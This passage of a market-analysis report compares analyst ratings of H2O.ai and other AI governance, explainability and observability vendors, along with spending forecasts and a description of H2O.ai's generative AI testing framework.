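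In Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), the analyst Lauren Kornutick advises buyers of these platforms to look for an inventory of every AI system they use, support for rules such as the EU AI Act, automatic enforcement of policies, and records that will satisfy an auditor. She says the inventory should cover AI from other suppliers, including AI built into ordinary business software. She does not list explainability among the features to look for.

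H2O.ai sells software for managing model risk. Its March 2025 release, *H2O.ai Becomes First to Bring Model Risk Management to Generative AI*, describes automated tests, human review, bias detection and explanation tools for checking a system before a company uses it. A bank could test its h2oGPTe assistant thoroughly this way without learning which chatbots its staff had signed up for.

The data science vendors DataRobot, Dataiku, Domino Data Lab and SAS are also missing from the 13, although Gartner had praised Domino's governance tools and SAS's model risk software a year earlier. IBM sells a data science platform and is a Leader in governance, but it qualified with a separate product, watsonx.governance. Buyers may have good reason to want that separation. ModelOp, which has a commercial interest because it sells an independent product, quotes Gartner's advice that companies "must retain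 independence from any single AI model or hosting provider". That is harder if the same supplier builds and monitors the models.

Explanation specialists fared no better than the platforms in the governance quadrant, which includes none of the companies known from the 2021 guide or from the 2023 category for explainability and model monitoring. It does include three from the 2025 guide, Credo AI, ModelOp and Monitaur. But competition for places was stiff. Holistic AI quotes Gartner as saying that more than 100 vendors market AI governance features and that few of their products meet a large company's needs.

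### From explanation to observability

Gartner now discusses explanation mostly as part of AI observability, which means collecting detailed records from AI systems in use and checking them for faults. Suppose a bank's AI assistant quotes the wrong interest rate. Ordinary monitoring software would record a quick response with no technical errors. An observability tool could compare the answer with the bank's rate sheet and raise an alert.

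In its October account of the 2026 AI Hype Cycle, Gartner (2026) calls observability one of the year's most consequential developments. It says 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and more than 60% expect to within two years, so many more systems will soon need monitoring. It also describes the market as immature and fragmented, with many products covering only one layer of an AI system. Gartner doesn't mention explainability in this account.

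In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that the growing importance of explainable AI would raise investment in observability for language models from 15% of generative AI deployments to 50% by 2028. It defined explainable AI almost word for word as it had in the 2021 Market Guide, but the product had changed. Gartner now recommended tracing, which means recording a model's reasoning steps and the source data behind each output.

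Tracing and Shapley values give different information. Tracing can show which documents a bank's assistant looked up, which helps when an answer is wrong. But the reasoning a language model writes out is not always the process that produced its answer. Shapley values have problems too, but they at least come from measuring how the model's output changes with its inputs.

In May, Gartner (2026) similarly predicted that 40% of organisations deploying AI will use dedicated observability tools by 2028 to monitor performance, bias and outputs. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and its forecasts give no sales figures for explanation tools. In July 2025, explainable AI still had an entry in Gartner's Hype Cycle for analytics and business intelligence, with SUPERWISE as a sample vendor.

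Gartner is adding categories for AI agents. Its 2026 Market Guide for guardian agents, which lists Polygraf AI as a representative vendor, covers software that supervises other AI agents and blocks risky actions. This software is similar to the runtime enforcement layer in the 2025 AI TRiSM guide. The 2025 guide seems to be the latest edition, and more specific reports now cover much of its subject.

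### What buyers spend

Gartner's public forecasts have no separate line for explainability. In August, Gartner (2026) estimated that companies would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, broken down as follows:

| Segment | 2026 spending | 2027 spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI application security | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | $433 million | $749 million |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million |
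| AI gateways | $251 million | $429 million |
| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |

Spending on explanation tools may be counted under "other", which makes up almost half of the total. It may also be counted in spending on data science platforms, since vendors like H2O.ai include such tools in the price. In a May forecast, Gartner (2026) put 2026 spending on those platforms at $29.9 billion, more than 100 times its August figure for governance platforms.

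The governance estimate is uncertain. In February, Gartner expected spending on AI governance to reach $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. Its August figure for governance platforms is 44% lower. Gartner may have narrowed the definition or become less optimistic. By either figure, governance is a much smaller market than the one in which H2O.ai is a Visionary.

The sale of Arize is a rare case in which the price of a specialist from the 2021 explainability list is known. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agreed in August to buy Arize for $915 million in cash and stock (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*). The deal had closed by 2 October (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*). Dynatrace said the purchase would strengthen its position in AI observability.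 Customers use Arize's main product to evaluate language model applications and agents during development and in use.

When Gartner listed Arize under explainability in 2021, the company already called itself an observability company (Le's announcement uses both terms). Explanation was one feature of its monitoring product, so Arize did not later change its business from explainability to monitoring. The price of the deal therefore shows that monitoring AI has become valuable, but not how much customers would pay for explanations alone.

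Gartner expects more deals of this kind. In the market for governance platforms, it thinks large vendors will probably keep their lead by adding AI features or integrating specialist products. Kornutick warns that such consolidation can make a start-up's finances safer but may leave its customers with a product that no longer meets their needs.

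## Ratings by other analysts and by customers

At least six analyst firms besides Gartner have evaluated H2O.ai since 2018. Forrester made it a Leader in two reports on specialised tools but put it in the third of four tiers in a report on broader AI platforms. ISG ranked it second of ten "emerging" providers in 2026. H2O.ai does not appear on Chartis's list for financial risk technology or Avasant's for responsible AI.

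### ISG's Buyers Guides

ISG, a technology research and advisory firm, publishes summaries of its ratings, so readers can check its placements of H2O.ai without relying on the company's account. ISG's *Machine Learning and Large Language Model Operations*, a 2025 guide to tools for building, deploying and monitoring models, covers 29 providers.

Product experience makes up 80% of the score. Half of that is capability, meaning what the software can do, and the rest is split equally between usability, reliability, adaptability and manageability. Customer experience makes up the other 20%, half for evidence from customers and half for cost and return on investment. ISG then sorts providers into four groups:

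- Exemplary: strong on product and customer experience
- Innovative: strong on product only
- Assurance: strong on customer experience only
- Merit: strong on neither

ISG rated H2O.ai Innovative, along with Alibaba Cloud, DataRobot and MathWorks. Thirteen providers were Exemplary, including Domino Data Lab, Dataiku and SAS, and Oracle had the highest overall score. ISG wrote that companies with poor customer scores had offered too few case studies or had failed to explain their commitment to customers. H2O.ai's customers may therefore be happier than its rating suggests. ISG used only public information to score companies that didn't fully take part. It recommends extra scrutiny of those ratings but doesn't name the companies in its summary.

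ISG's *AI Platforms Emerging Providers Buyers Guide* (2026) ranks Domino first, H2O.ai second and Hugging Face third. ISG again rated H2O.ai Innovative, with a product score in the top three and a customer score in the lower half. H2O.ai could still come second because the product score makes up 80% of the total and the customer score 20%. With these weights, a company that scores 80 for product and 50 for customer experience gets 74 overall, while one that scores 70 and 80 gets 72.

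H2O.ai also faced weaker competition in 2026, because the guide leaves out Oracle, Databricks, DataRobot and the large cloud companies, all of which were in the 2025 guide. Its second place is a good result among specialists, but it doesn't show that H2O.ai had overtaken the companies rated above it in 2025.

### Forrester's Waves

Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, plots vendors on a chart called a Wave. The vertical axis shows the score for the current product, and the horizontal axis shows the score for strategy. The tiers, from highest to lowest, are Leaders, Strong Performers, Contenders and Challengers, so "Challenger" is a much lower rating in a Wave than in a Magic Quadrant.

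H2O.ai's first known Wave placement was in a 2018 report on tools for data scientists who write code in notebooks (documents that combine code with its results). H2O.ai reported in *H2O.ai Named a Strong Performer in Notebook-Based Predictive Analytics and Machine Learning* (2018) that it had the highest strategy score of the nine vendors.

In May 2019, *The Forrester New Wave™: Automation-Focused Machine Learning Solutions, Q2 2019* (Carlsson and Gualtieri, 2019) named H2O.ai, DataRobot and dotData as Leaders among nine vendors. A New Wave was a lighter evaluation for young markets, with ten criteria, a survey and a 90-minute briefing from each vendor. Forrester found that Leaders stood out for explainability and feature engineering (deriving useful inputs from raw data). Explainability seems to have counted for more in this evaluation than in any of Gartner's quadrants.

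H2O.ai reported in *Customers Praise H2O.ai’s Feature Engineering, Model Explainability, and Implementation Support* (2019) that it had the top rating on six of the ten criteria. One was evaluation, under which Forrester asked about explanation tools. A customer told Forrester that interpretability "allows me to trust the output". This testimony is useful, but Forrester asked each vendor for only two customer references, and the vendor chose them. Carlsson and Gualtieri wanted better ModelOps from H2O.ai, such as tests that run two versions of a model side by side.

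*The Forrester Wave™: Notebook-Based Predictive Analytics And Machine Learning, Q3 2020* (Carlsson and Gualtieri, 2020), the next notebook report, covered 12 vendors but not H2O.ai. Domino was rated a Leader. Forrester had probably moved H2O.ai out of this category when it began treating automated machine learning as a separate market.

*The Forrester Wave™: AI/ML Platforms, Q3 2022* (Gualtieri, Curran and colleagues, 2022) was the hardest test, because it covered platforms of all kinds. The analysts scored 15 vendors on 25 criteria and rated H2O.ai a Contender, alongside Cloudera, RapidMiner and RStudio. They praised its model training and called its automation "world-class". They listed ModelOps as a strength, so H2O.ai had apparently fixed the main weakness from 2019. But they found that its data management and security needed work, that partners couldn't easily add features, and that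 it had too few tools for people outside the data science team.

Explainability didn't decide the top places this time, since Gualtieri and colleagues named C3 AI a Leader while saying it needed to improve in that area. H2O.ai had little reason to publicise its result, but the report is public because Palantir, another Leader, hosts a copy.

In early 2024, Forrester assessed 12 vendors for a Wave on computer vision, meaning software that interprets images, and again named H2O.ai a Leader. The source for this rating is H2O.ai's own announcement, *H2O.ai Emerges as a Leader in Computer Vision Tools* (2024), which carries a note that h2oGPTe generated the text "with editing by Forrester".

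H2O.ai isn't among the 15 vendors in the latest Wave on AI platforms, published in the third quarter of 2026 (Forrester, 2026). Forrester said AI agents had changed the category, so it now also judged how well a platform carries out a company's business processes. It included workflow and business software companies such as ServiceNow, UiPath and Salesforce. This change can't fully explain H2O.ai's absence, because DataRobot, Dataiku and SAS were still included and H2O.ai also sells agents. H2O.ai may have missed an entry requirement or attracted too few questions from Forrester's clients, which was a ground for exclusion in 2022.

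### Other ratings of AI platforms

Four more firms have published lists that include H2O.ai:

- IDC assessed it in October 2020 as one of 11 advanced machine learning platforms. IDC's release names the vendors without placing them.
- Everest Group made it a Major Contender in 2022, one tier below the Leaders, among 18 vendors of MLOps, a near-synonym for ModelOps.
- Nucleus Research (2024) called it an Accelerator, a label for products that are easier to use and quick to install.
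- Aragon Research's *Building Your AI Foundation* (2024) lists it among 17 AI platform providers, a broad group that also includes OpenAI and Anthropic.

DataRobot and Domino Data Lab are useful comparisons here too:

| Rating | H2O.ai | DataRobot | Domino Data Lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forrester, automated machine learning, 2019 | Leader | Leader | Not included |
| Forrester, AI/ML platforms, 2022 | Contender | Leader | Not included |
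| Everest Group, MLOps, 2022 | Major Contender | Leader | Major Contender |
| Nucleus Research, data science, 2024 | Accelerator | Accelerator | Not named |
| ISG, model operations, 2025 | Innovative | Innovative | Exemplary |
| ISG, emerging providers, 2026 | Innovative (second overall) | Not included | Exemplary (first overall) |
| Forrester, AI platforms, 2026 | Not included | Included | Not included |

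When these firms rated H2O.ai alongside DataRobot or Domino, they always put H2O.ai in the same group or a lower one. Gartner's quadrants have been less consistent, since in 2019 H2O.ai was a Visionary and Domino was a Niche Player.

### Lists for model risk and AI governance

Chartis' *RiskTech AI 50 2024* (2024) ranks companies that use AI in financial risk management, a field in which H2O.ai has many customers. Chartis scored each company on impact, deployment, strategy and innovation, and averaged the four scores. Oracle came first with 78.38, ahead of MathWorks and Moody's. H2O.ai is not in the top 50 or among the 12 "ones to watch", and it won no category award. ValidMind won the award for tools that validate AI models, and Iguazio won the one for ModelOps.

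H2O.ai's absence from the Chartis ranking isn't strong evidence against its risk tools. The ranking also omits SAS, whose model risk software Gartner praised a year later. Chartis also published the ranking before H2O.ai announced its framework for testing generative AI.

Avasant, a research and consulting firm, published *Responsible AI Platforms 2025 RadarView™* (2025) three months after that announcement. The report profiled 12 vendors, including Credo AI, Fiddler, Holistic AI, IBM and Monitaur, but not H2O.ai. Selling a data science platform didn't rule a company out, since Domino was included. The evaluation relied mainly on information from vendors, along with briefings, public disclosures and checks with clients.

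The IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026*, published in January 2026 by the professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorts services into four categories: policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and consulting. It covers only "comprehensive" providers and leaves out those that offer just one component, such as a tool for evaluating models. H2O.ai's framework fits the technical assessment category but might be too narrow for the company to be included. The IAPP relied mostly on public information and calls its selection a starting point, so a company's absence from the report would prove little.

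Forrester assessed ten vendors of governance software in 2025 and named Credo AI a Leader, according to Credo AI (2025). IDC named Dataiku a Leader that December, according to TechIntelPro's *Dataiku Named a Leader in Unified AI Governance Platforms by IDC* (2025). Dataiku was absent from Gartner's governance quadrant six months later, so analysts disagree about whether a platform for building models can also be a governance platform. H2O.ai does not appear to have announced a place in the Forrester or IDC report.

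### H2O.ai's framework for testing generative AI

H2O.ai announced its model risk management framework for generative AI, part of h2oGPTe, on 6 March 2025. The company calls its method Human-Calibrated Automated Testing. *H2O.ai Introduces Model Risk Management Framework for GenAI in Regulated Industries* (2025) outlines the steps, which a bank might apply to an assistant that answers questions about mortgages.

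The software first writes the test questions. It sorts the bank's documents by topic and samples from each topic, so that an unusual one such as early repayment isn't lost among hundreds of questions about interest rates. A language model then drafts questions about the samples.

Next, the software scores the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can estimate whether an answer matches the source document. This is fast but can miss small errors, such as "the fee is 3%" instead of "the fee is 2%", because the two sentences have almost the same embedding.

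People therefore grade some of the answers, and a calibration model learns to predict a human grade from the automatic scores. A technique called conformal prediction adds a margin of error. In a simple version, the bank takes 99 human-graded answers that the calibration model hasn't seen and measures how far each prediction was from the human grade. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and picks the 90th. If that error is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, a new answer with a predicted grade of 0.80 gets a range of 0.65 to 0.95. On average, at least 90% of such ranges will contain the grade a person would have given, provided the new answers resemble the 99. If the pass mark is 0.70, this answer could pass or fail, so a person should read it.

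The software then searches for weaknesses by grouping similar failures and comparing results across two factors at once. This might show that the assistant does badly on long questions about early repayment. The bank can fix the fault or add a guardrail that blocks such questions. Robustness tests use reworded, noisy, hostile or unfamiliar questions.

H2O.ai also promises bias detection in the announcement but doesn't explain how it works. A common test is to change only a customer's name or age and check whether the answer changes. For explainability, H2O.ai lists charts, interactive tools and evaluation based on machine learning. These probably help a reviewer understand the test results more than they show why the language model gave a particular answer. They differ from Shapley values, which show how much each input contributed to a credit model's prediction.

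H2O.ai called the framework the industry's first. Chartis had already given ValidMind its award for validating AI models, although the award doesn't specify generative AI. H2O.ai also says it has trained staff at 14 financial institutions, including Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Both banks are investors in H2O.ai, according to *H2O.ai Named a Visionary for 3rd Consecutive Year* (2025). Training staff doesn't mean that the banks use the framework.

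### Reviews on Gartner Peer Insights

In May 2026, Peer Insights, Gartner's customer review site, had 130 reviews of H2O.ai, with an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. Gartner lists the reviews under cloud AI developer services and under data science and machine learning platforms, not under AI governance.

A year earlier, H2O.ai had cited 109 reviews, 64% of them with five stars (*H2O.ai Named a Visionary for 3rd Consecutive Year*). If that share stayed the same, the other reviews must average about 3.9 stars to produce an overall rating of 4.6, so most of those reviewers were still fairly satisfied.

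People choose whether to write a review, though, and this can distort the average. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, of whom 700 are satisfied. If 15% of the satisfied users and 5% of the others write reviews, the site gets 105 good reviews and 15 bad ones. About 88% of users then appear to be satisfied, when the true figure is 70%. The average could also be too low if angry customers are more likely to write reviews. H2O.ai claims more than 20,000 organisations as users, so 130 reviews are a tiny sample.

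The reviews show that H2O.ai has satisfied customers, and buyers can learn about recurring problems from the written comments. The reviews don't contradict ISG's low customer rating, because ISG looked at case studies, costs and support for customers instead of averaging users' opinions.

### Where the ratings agree

The analysts' methods differ mainly in how much weight they give the product. ISG bases 80% of its score on the product and calls ratings based on market execution and vision "flawed", clearly criticizing Gartner's approach. Forrester scores strategy on a separate axis, as Gartner does with vision. Forrester also gets much of its evidence from vendors and the customers they recommend, as Gartner did until 2021. None of the firms describes running competing products on the same data.

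Even so, the analyst firms broadly agree that H2O.ai is good at building models. Forrester praised its automation in 2019 and 2022, and ISG rated its product highly in both guides. Forrester and Gartner also both found weaknesses in data management. This agreement is some evidence that the findings are right, although the firms may have heard the same presentations and spoken to some of the same customers.

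Analysts agree less about how easy H2O.ai is to use and buy. Nucleus grouped it with the easier products, while Forrester wrote in 2019 that H2O.ai had designed Driverless AI for data scientists "first and foremost". H2O.ai says Forrester gave it the highest possible score for flexible and transparent pricing in the 2024 computer vision report (*H2O.ai Emerges as a Leader in Computer Vision Tools*). A year later, Gartner warned that customers found H2O.ai's cloud prices hard to understand. Forrester and Gartner were rating different products, so both could be right.
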